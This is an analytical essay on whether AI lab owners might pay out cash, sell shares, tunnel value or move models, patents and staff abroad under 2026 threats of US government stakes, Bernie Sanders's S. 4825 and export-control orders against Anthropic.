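The idea of giving the government stakes in major AI companies came partly from the industry. An unnamed source told reporters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested it to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give people a share of the growth from AI, but left open how to fund it. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly wants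 all AI companies to give the US government*. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 5 percent stake in it would have been worth about $48 billion.

The talks have produced no published plan. The Congressional Research Service's August note, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), found that the White House had released no details as of July. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in the company, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In an interview on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the leading labs. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

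A gift of 5 percent would give owners little reason to take money out. Even if they were certain the gift would happen, they would keep 95 cents of every dollar they left in the company. If the government bought shares at the market price instead, owners would lose nothing.

It may be hard to tell whether such a gift is voluntary. Tomz and Wright count a sale under government pressure as expropriation, and a company that depends on official goodwill might give up shares under similar pressure. Altman wasn't reacting to Sanders's bill, since he raised the idea more than a year before it was introduced, but he may have hoped that a small stake would prevent demands for a larger one.

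Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling other technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). He also complained that too many of them thought it could never happen in America. His remarks are therefore better evidence that many executives did not expect nationalization than that many did.

### Control without ownership

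The government can also control what a lab does without owning any of it. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

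The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without that technique.

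In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 Anthropic announced that officials had relaxed the controls, and both models returned (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

The order did not change how much of Anthropic its shareholders owned, but for eighteen days the company could not freely sell its best product. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether investors had fully allowed for the government's power to switch off the company's main product overnight.

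The threat of an export order gives owners less reason to pay out cash than a threat to their shares does. An export order cuts a company's revenue but does not take its cash, which the company may need to survive until the order ends. Owners who fear more orders have a better reason to sell some of their shares. Moving the models abroad would be difficult once an order was in force, because the transfer would need a license.

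Anthropic has asked for a more predictable form of government control. In its June statement, the company supported a legal power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government also be able to block risky training. He also wants a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI, and Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of it, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

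A power to block training would mostly threaten the value of future models. Labs might respond by building fewer data centers, but their owners would gain little by taking out money the labs already have.

### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation of AI, but any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump told TIME (2026) that regulation can put AI companies out of business.

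S. 4825 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so a member would have to reintroduce it. Republicans were skeptical from the start. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further than both Trump's remarks and the bill, calling for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

| Proposal or action | What owners would lose | Position in early December 2026 |
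|---|---|---|
| Federal stakes by agreement | Perhaps 5 percent of the company | Trump says he "might"; no published plan |
| S. 4825 | Half of the company, without payment | Lapses in January unless a member reintroduces it |
| Export-control orders | No shares, but revenue while the order lasts | The government used one in June, then relaxed it |
| Power to block training | No shares, but some future models | Amodei proposed it in November |

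A lab's owners could reasonably expect more government control in the next two years, and possibly a small federal stake. A large compulsory transfer seems unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. After that, the risk depends heavily on who wins the 2028 elections.

### How S. 4825 would take half of a company

The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes revenue from large AI data centers, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill would therefore apply to chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI labs.

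S. 4825 is legally a tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then hold half. Someone who owned 10 percent of the company would own 5 percent after the transfer. Neither the company nor its shareholders would receive any money. The Treasury would get half of each class of shares, so founders with special voting shares would lose half of their voting power too. A company could not block the transfer through its charter. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law.

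A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of other shareholders' financial interests. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. This would be an expropriation, though of a slightly smaller stake than the 51 percent that Argentina took in YPF.

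The state would pay nothing, but the owners would keep half of whatever was in the company. Once the tax was certain, a dollar left inside would be worth 50 cents to them, the same as if the state took everything and marginal compensation was 0.5. The owners would gain from leaving money in the company only if it grew to more than twice what it would elsewhere. If they saw only a 5 percent chance of the tax before they could next act, the dollar would be worth 97.5 cents. Even a small cost of paying out early, such as extra tax, would then justify waiting.

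### The avoidance rules

The bill's drafters clearly expected companies to try to avoid the tax. Under one rule, buying back shares does not reduce the number a company owes the government. For example, a company worth $100 billion with 100 million shares might spend $20 billion buying back 20 million of them. It would still owe the government 100 million shares, although other shareholders would hold only 80 million.

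| Use of $20 billion before the tax | Government's share of the company | Value of that share | Value to the original owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the company | 50 percent | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Buy back shares at $1,000 each | 55.6 percent | $44.4 billion | $55.6 billion |
| Pay a dividend | 50 percent | $40 billion | $60 billion |

The last column includes the cash the owners received. In this example, the rule removes a little under half of what the owners would gain from the buyback. It removes more of that gain if investors already expect the tax. If they were certain of it, the shares would trade at $500, the company would buy back 40 million, and the government's stake would still be worth $50 billion. The rule has no stated cutoff date, so a company might owe shares for buybacks it made years ago.

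The tax also covers employees' share awards. Whenever a company delivers shares to staff after the first payment, it must give the government an equal number, even if it promised the awards before the law existed. Delivering the shares earlier would not avoid this, because the company would then have to match them in the first payment.

The same rule applies when a company sells new shares to investors. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the government, raises $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, so the government's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. Raising money this way would be expensive for any lab that needs a lot of outside capital.

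The bill would also treat a foreign company as American if it acquires substantially all of an AI company's property and meets either of two conditions. The first is that the AI company's old shareholders own more than half of the foreign company. The second is that executives still run the new group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. The bill exempts groups with substantial business in the foreign country where the new parent is registered, but a lab with most of its staff and computers in the United States would probably struggle to qualify for the exemption.

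A company that pays too little would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to 60 percent. In the example of the company with 100 million shares, it would owe 150 million new shares instead of 100 million. The separate penalty for failing to file a return is only $1 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a company that did not file would presumably also have underpaid and so owe the extra shares.

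### What the text leaves open

The largest gap is that S. 4825 has no rule about dividends paid before the tax. Britain's 1977 Act let the state recover special dividends paid well before the takeover, but under S. 4825 a company could pay one even in the 90 days after the bill became law. By then the tax would be nearly certain, and the owners would keep all of each dollar they took out instead of half.

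A company without spare cash might be able to give its shareholders promissory notes instead. The bill counts stock and partnership interests, but not debt, as equity, so the government would receive half of a company that owed money to the shareholders who used to own all of it. Ordinary limits on dividends and protections for creditors would still apply.

This gap may reduce the pressure to take money out in 2026, because owners who can still pay themselves after the bill passes have no need to do so while its chances are poor. But a later version could include a look-back clause, perhaps one reaching back to the day it was introduced, and owners who expected that would have a reason to act sooner.

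The rules on moving abroad do not cover partial transfers of technology. A lab could license one model to a foreign company, assign it some patents or help a research team move there without transferring "substantially all" of its property. If the foreign company were the lab's own subsidiary, the government would still get half of it indirectly. If the lab's shareholders owned the company directly and it paid less than the technology was worth, the shareholders would keep value they would otherwise have had to share. The rules also do not cover a sale to an unrelated foreign company managed abroad.

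Companies that do both AI and other business would have 90 days to split in two, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the split, but the bill has no rules for dividing cash, debts, general patents or staff who work for both parts. Google, for example, develops AI models and also runs a search engine. Its shareholders would keep all of the non-AI business but only half of the AI business, so a dollar of cash would be worth twice as much to them in the non-AI business. They would therefore prefer to put cash there and debts in the AI business.

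After the split, the two companies could not share directors, finance each other or form joint ventures. The bill does not forbid ordinary contracts between them, so the AI company could start out bound by a contract to supply its former parent at low prices for years. This would resemble the tunneling that Marcilli's minority owners complained about. It is a much smaller concern at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose business is nearly all AI.

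Some of the bill's wording on the split is unclear. One clause delays the tax until a company has finished splitting, while another starts it no later than the deadline. A company that missed the deadline could argue that it owed nothing yet. The bill also says that no entity with other business may "hold" an AI company. A literal reading might force Amazon to sell its shares in Anthropic, though the drafters may have meant only controlling owners.

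### The arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth and have the power to slow the technology down. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. It adds that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had invested, but the fund and its payments would shrink.

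After taking half of these companies to share their wealth, the state might also drain cash from them to fund the payments. At five percent of $7 trillion, the payments would come to $350 billion a year. If the commission kept its shares and relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total, because private shareholders would get the other half. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service expects American AI investment to reach in 2026.

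The bill presents OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. The two labs did propose such funds, but that does not mean they support a 50 percent tax. The bill quotes Musk as supporting government checks for everyone, which would not require a fund.

Opponents worry about what the government would do as an owner. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. But the June order gave the government great power over a lab in which it owned no shares, so rejecting public ownership would not remove this danger. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership, and argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls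 for central management.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and members might be reluctant to let a company collapse if their voters' payments depended on that company.

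The bill may also be unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. The government must pay for property it takes but not for taxes it collects, so the outcome could depend largely on whether judges accepted the transfer of half a company's shares as a tax. If they ruled it a taking, the owners could be entitled to full compensation. Owners who thought a challenge had an even chance of succeeding would value a dollar left in the company at about 75 cents once the bill passed, instead of 50, and would have less to gain from paying it out.

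## AI labs: dividends, share sales and related-party deals

S. 4825 has no rule against paying a special dividend before the tax takes effect, but a lab can safely pay out only money it doesn't need. The figures are clearest for Anthropic, which published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### Dividends

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Revenue growth also slowed to 47 percent over the quarter, from 144 percent over the previous one, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the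 third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The company's net loss for the first half of the year was much larger, at $80.7 billion. But $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The charge arose because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of notes it had issued to investors, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz also reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and says that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised.

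The public offering and a private share sale to seven technology companies then brought in $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this probably went to Anthropic itself, so it may now hold close to $250 billion. Delaware's limit on dividends would hardly constrain a company that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion.

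However, Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, almost all of it on computing power and data centers. That is more than three times its cash. If it paid a $100 billion dividend, it would probably have to raise the money again from lenders or new shareholders. Suppliers might sue to undo the dividend if it left Anthropic with too little to meet its contracts. Many of the shareholders would also have invested only recently, so they would be getting back some of their own money, minus tax.

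The result of the keep-or-pay-out test depends heavily on how the dollar is used. The table covers the case where the state pays nothing for what it takes and paying out early costs the owners nothing. The last two columns show how likely a takeover within a year would have to be for the owners to gain by paying out.

| Use of a dollar inside the lab | Extra return in a year | State takes half the shares | State takes the whole company |
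|---|---|---|---|
| Sits in the bank | None | Any chance | Any chance |
| Replaces borrowing at 9 percent, when owners could earn 5 percent elsewhere | About 4 cents | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| Pays for fast growth | 30 cents | 46 percent | 23 percent |

Anthropic intends most of its cash for the last use, although the 30 cents is only an illustration. The company seems to agree that it should keep the money, since Mowshowitz titled a section on its prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends".

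OpenAI has less room to pay dividends than Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and that its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. That would be about $13.6 billion, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. OpenAI also needs more money up front because it buys more of its own chips and servers, while Anthropic relies more on renting. OpenAI could pay a large dividend only with money from investors or lenders.

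SpaceX, which has owned the AI lab xAI since February 2026, is different because it also has large rocket and satellite internet businesses. It went public at a value of $1.77 trillion (Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*). If Congress passed S. 4825 and SpaceX split in two, its owners, like Google's, would want the cash to go to the non-AI company, where they could keep it from the government without paying a dividend.

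A lab would have more reason to pay dividends if it earned more than it could usefully spend. This could happen if the market matured or if the government limited the training of new models. Under such a limit, though, the lab would still owe suppliers for the computing power it had ordered.

Owners might also want a payout if a takeover became nearly certain. A lab that returned spare cash would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mature company. It would be much more suspicious if the lab borrowed to pay a dividend while it was still short of money for computing power.

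### Share sales

Employees and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic cashed out an estimated $14 billion in private share sales over the five years to June 2026, according to reporting by The Information that Wilson summarizes. OpenAI completed at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. In October 2025 alone, OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to press reports at the time.

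Many such sales are tender offers, in which a company arranges for approved buyers to purchase shares from employees or early investors. Anthropic's first sale, in May 2025, was instead a buyback, which takes cash out of the company much as a dividend does.

The timing of the sales is a useful test of whether fear of a takeover caused them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2021 onward | OpenAI arranges at least eight share sales |
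| May 2025 | Anthropic's first buyback |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic arranges another sale |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic submits a draft prospectus |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump talks about federal stakes in AI labs |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's best models |
| July 2026 | Brokers find almost no one willing to sell Anthropic shares |
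| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic's shares start trading |

OpenAI's share sales began years before the 2026 proposals, which therefore cannot explain the practice, though they could in principle explain a later sale. Altman had reportedly suggested government stakes before the October 2025 round, but a stake as small as the 5 percent he later proposed would be a weak reason to sell.

Anthropic (2026) announced its draft prospectus four days before Trump's remarks, and companies normally need months to prepare one. But the company was already in conflict with the government. In February, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A general worry about politics could therefore have contributed to the decision to go public.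 The cost of computing power is a simpler explanation, and Wilson gives it as the reason both labs need a public offering.

Brokers said there were almost no sellers of Anthropic shares in July, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). The few shares that changed hands implied a value of $1.2 trillion, about a quarter more than in May. If shareholders had started to fear a seizure in June, many should have wanted to sell the next month.

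The high price is weaker evidence than the lack of sellers, because a shortage of sellers pushes the price up by itself. Holders may also have been waiting for the public offering. But anyone who expected an uncompensated seizure soon would have had good reason to sell at a $1.2 trillion valuation.

#### Why employees sell anyway

Employees at private companies may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it. When the company arranges a sale, they get cash to pay the bill. The sale also helps the company keep staff who might leave for an employer whose shares they could sell. Javier Avalos, who runs the data company Caplight, said firms start to feel "a lot of pressure" to arrange sales once employees have held their shares for a while.

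Employees' wish to spread their risks is probably an even stronger motive now. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of its shares (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though founders and early staff presumably hold much more than recent hires.

#### The public offering

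Under the offering plan of November 10, Anthropic's existing shareholders were to sell only 23.6 million of the 825 million shares, or about 3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Anthropic itself was to sell the rest.

The offering later grew to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. If existing shareholders accounted for the same proportion of the larger offering, they received about $2.7 billion and the company received nearly $91 billion. Owners who expected to lose the company without compensation would have wanted to sell far more of their own shares.

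Insiders may not have been free to sell. Large insider sales worry new investors, so the banks that run an offering usually make existing holders sign lock-ups, which stop them from selling for a set period, often 180 days. A lock-up of that length would prevent most of Anthropic's staff and early investors from selling until mid-May 2027. A surge of sales after a lock-up ends would be poor evidence that insiders feared the government, because many employees would be getting their first chance to sell freely.

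New investors don't seem to have expected a large uncompensated takeover either. About two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, they paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares traded above $110 on December 1. But investors who expected enough growth could have paid $83 even if they thought a takeover was fairly likely.

### Deals with suppliers, investors and founders' other companies

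To tunnel money out of a lab, a person or company must be able to make the lab accept a bad deal, and must own a larger share of the other party than of the lab. At Anthropic, those with control and the companies with the largest contracts are mostly different.

The founders and a trust control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Most shares held by strategic business partners have no votes.

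Those partners still do a great deal of business with the company. Google, for example, is a shareholder, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If Google overcharged by 1 percent on that contract, about $1.2 billion would move from Anthropic to Google. Anthropic also made about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who bought through cloud providers' marketplaces, and it pays those providers fees.

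If a supplier that owns 10 percent of a lab overcharges it by a dollar, the supplier gains the dollar and loses about 10 cents on its shares. If the state were certain to take half of every owner's stake, the supplier would lose only about 5 cents. The supplier has nearly as much reason to overcharge without the threat of a takeover, so high prices would be weak evidence that it feared one. Competition limits how much a supplier can charge. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it can move work between them according to price and performance.

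#### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that a subsidiary of Anthropic leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and owes rent each quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

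A government that took shares in Anthropic would share the burden of this debt. But the notes pay for chips that Anthropic uses, and they leave cash in the company. The agreement also took effect on March 31, 2026, more than two months before Trump's remarks. The agreement looks like ordinary supplier finance on a huge scale. It would be tunneling only if Broadcom were charging too much for the chips or the loan, and someone at Anthropic with a reason to favor Broadcom had agreed to it. The published terms are not evidence of either.

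Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic money in stages. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Part of Google's share purchase in November counted toward money it had already promised. These deals bring cash into the lab, so investors could use them to extract value only if the shares were underpriced or the supply contracts overpriced.

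#### Companies with the same founder

The risk of tunneling is higher when one person controls both sides of a deal. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged in February 2026. The price in such a merger determines how much of the combined company each group of shareholders gets, so a controlling owner with a larger stake in one company could gain by overvaluing it.

That possibility does not show the price was unfair. The merger had an obvious business purpose, since xAI needed money for data centers and SpaceX had other income. It also took place four months before the federal proposals of June 2026. A later sale of xAI's technology to another company Musk controlled would deserve closer attention, particularly if the government had announced a takeover by then and the buyer paid less than outsiders had offered.

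#### What the safeguards would catch

American public companies must disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a large voting shareholder has a material interest. This rule now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX, but it will not apply to OpenAI as long as it stays private. The rule might not cover deals with a supplier that holds a large stake in nonvoting shares.

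Disclosures also show who made a deal more clearly than whether the price was fair. Anthropic published its main financing contracts but blacked out the price of the chips, Google's revenue targets and several prices at which investors' claims convert into shares. Companies may withhold details that are not material and that they treat as private. Outside investors therefore can't easily compare Anthropic's terms with those other customers get, though a government considering a takeover could probably demand the full contracts.

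Independent directors would see more, because Nasdaq requires an audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party deals. This rule applies to Anthropic even though it can opt out of some Nasdaq rules on board independence. Rijo explains that Anthropic can do so as a "controlled company", because the trust can elect most of its directors. The trust may also help prevent tunneling, since its trustees would not profit from it. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

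Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This makes it harder for shareholders to challenge a decision that costs them money for the sake of safety. But this status does little to protect a director with a personal stake in a deal, because Delaware law protects these balancing decisions only if the director is disinterested.

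OpenAI has a different safeguard. A nonprofit holds 26 percent of its stock and appoints its whole board, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026). The nonprofit would receive 26 cents of every dollar OpenAI paid in dividends, but nothing from a dollar that insiders tunneled out. State attorneys general can sue to protect charitable assets, so those insiders could face a government lawsuit even if no shareholder complained.

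Like the Delaware rules in the Sinclair case, these safeguards would do little to stop a dividend that treats all shareholders equally.

### Government ownership as a stated risk

Anthropic spends about 94 pages of its prospectus on risks. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks, alongside the dispute with the Pentagon. The company also warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus in June but has not yet gone public.

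Porcaro thinks Anthropic's prospectus may leave out a more specific danger, that the government could seize control of the company cheaply. This is compatible with Nolan's account, because a company can warn about nationalization in general without discussing that possibility.

Neither account is good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect a takeover. Companies list remote risks partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding something, and this prospectus also covers threats to humanity's existence. Leaving a risk out wouldn't show that managers had never considered it, either.

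Porcaro's method would use Anthropic's unusual share structure. The government would take only the founders' special share and the trust's shares, which together give control of the board but carry no right to profits. It would have to pay something, because control of Anthropic is valuable, but perhaps far less than the company's full value. Other shareholders might struggle to win compensation, since they would keep their shares and had already accepted that the trust could act against their financial interests. Porcaro calls the approach novel and thinks courts might be skeptical of it.

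Such a seizure would give ordinary shareholders a reason to want cash paid out beforehand, even though they would keep all their shares, because directors chosen by the government would afterward decide whether Anthropic ever paid a dividend. But ordinary shareholders could not force the present board to pay one either. The trust elects most of that board, and the trustees have no financial interest in a payout.

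## AI labs: moving models, intellectual property and staff

A dividend takes cash out of a lab but leaves its models and researchers in place. Owners who expected nationalization might try to move those too, as Paribas moved its foreign subsidiaries in 1981, but a model is a very different kind of property from a bank or an oil field.

### How a model differs from an oil field

Serving customers doesn't use up a model, so an AI lab can't run down its stock before nationalization the way an oil company can by shipping oil abroad. Even if the lab copied its model weights abroad, the originals would stay behind, and a state that took over the lab could still run the same model.

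The state would lose exclusive use of the model. Two companies selling access to an identical model would probably compete until the price fell close to the cost of running it, so the copy would be worth much less to its new owner than the original had been to the lab. To deprive the state of the model, the owners would have to delete every original. Doing so would earn them nothing and would be difficult because cloud companies run some labs' models in their own data centers.

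A model also loses value as rivals release better ones. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model whose weights anyone could download.

Suppose a lab has finished a model that loses 10 percent of its value each month as rivals catch up. Waiting three months to release it would cost the lab 27 percent of that value. A 10 percent annual risk of seizure without compensation would, by itself, reduce the model's expected value by only about 2.5 percent over the same three months. The expected loss from seizure would match the loss from competition only if the chance of seizure within those months were about one in four.

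### What running down a lab would mean

Computing power is the nearest thing a lab has to a limited stock, because a chip can't run models for customers and train next year's model at the same time. Owners who expected to lose the lab could move chips from research to serving customers, much as the oil companies in Venezuela kept pumping while they cut exploration. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on running models for customers. A lab with a similar split could more than triple its capacity to serve customers by stopping research, but its sales would soon suffer as its models fell behind.

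The owners could also release new models sooner, with less testing, and drop research that would take years to pay off. They could try to sell more access, for example by offering large discounts to customers who paid for several years in advance. Advance payment is the closest equivalent to pumping oil faster because it brings future income forward. If the owners then took that money out of the company, the state would inherit an obligation to serve those customers for years without further payment.

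Competition already pushes labs toward most of these steps. A lab losing customers to a rival will hurry its next release, cut prices and move researchers to products that sell soon. To tell whether a takeover threat caused such changes, an analyst would want to compare the lab with another that faced the same rivals but no threat. S. 4825 would cover every large American AI company, so the comparison lab would probably have to be foreign. Advance payments would be easier to attribute to the threat, particularly if a lab with plenty of cash began asking for them after a bill passed and then paid out the proceeds.

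A threat can also slow releases. After the export order against Anthropic in June 2026, Roytburg reported that David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. If officials react to what a lab releases, its owners may feel safer keeping a powerful model for internal use.

### What could leave, and how fast

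A lab could move its model weights faster than its other intellectual property or its staff. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that abroad in under half an hour. Labs make this harder. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, to prevent theft. A lab's owners could lift such a limit, but its security staff would notice.

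Whoever received the weights would need computing power to use them. One server of high-end AI chips, at several hundred thousand dollars, may be enough to run one copy of a large model. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, and training a successor takes even more. Without a successor, the copy would soon be obsolete. If it lost 10 percent of its value each month, it would keep 28 percent after a year.

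A company can assign its patents to a sister company abroad in a day, but this may achieve little. American patents apply only in the United States, and if the federal government uses a patented invention, the owner can claim compensation but cannot stop the use. That rule may not cover everything a state-owned lab sells to private customers, so the sister company might still have some leverage.

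Trade secrets, such as training methods and the results of failed experiments, are probably worth more to a lab than patents. Documents that record them are as easy to copy as weights, and the state would still get the originals. But the United States generally taxes a company that transfers valuable intellectual property to a foreign affiliate as if it had sold the property, so a large transfer could be expensive.

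Researchers can resign at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Moving abroad takes longer because people need visas and have families to consider. A new employer may also have to replace the shares researchers give up by leaving.

Contracts for computing power are the hardest to move. A lab may be able to transfer a contract to another company with the supplier's consent, but the data center stays where it is. A new one abroad would need land, electricity and chips, and could take years to build. The lab might still owe money for the capacity it had ordered at home.

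| What leaves | Time needed | Main cost | Needs data centers abroad? | Main legal barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Under an hour, if the lab lifts its own limits | Loss of exclusivity | Yes | Export orders |
| Patents | About a day | Tax | No | Tax rules on transfers abroad |
| Trade secrets | Hours for documents | Tax and loss of secrecy | Yes, to train models with them | Export rules on controlled technology |
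| Research staff | A day to resign, months to move abroad | Replacing lost shares | Yes, for most of their work | Visas; few barriers to leaving |
| Computing power | Months or years | Billions of dollars for a large lab | Yes | Supplier's consent and chip licenses |

### American export rules

The United States has no standing export control specifically for model weights, though it briefly had one on paper. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control category for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The rule also covered such weights if a company produced them abroad in a facility that used certain American-controlled chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. A lab therefore could not have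 escaped the rule simply by training its next model overseas.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, a new rule removed the category for model weights along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

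The general export rules still apply. The Commerce Department has long treated sending software abroad, or letting people abroad download it, as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It has not counted foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they receive no code. Copying weights to a data center in London would therefore be an export, but selling access from Virginia to a customer in London normally would not. The order of June 2026 departed from this by treating access as an export. Mayer Brown (2026) says the order may also be the first to control a model itself, not just its weights or source code.

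An export needs a license only if the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Now that the weights category is gone, a lab could probably send its weights to a subsidiary in Britain without a license. But Commerce could restrict the lab by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. Owners can therefore rely on this only until officials start to worry about a transfer.

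If an American company tells a foreign employee about controlled technology, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's home country, even if the knowledge never leaves the United States. Knowledge that is not on the control lists can mostly move freely, and the rules generally don't cover information a company has made public.

The November rule makes it harder to build computing capacity in some places a lab might move to. Morrison Foerster says the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying users whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. An American lab could therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a lab that had moved its headquarters there. The rule does not add or restore license requirements for Britain or Canada.

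### Manus

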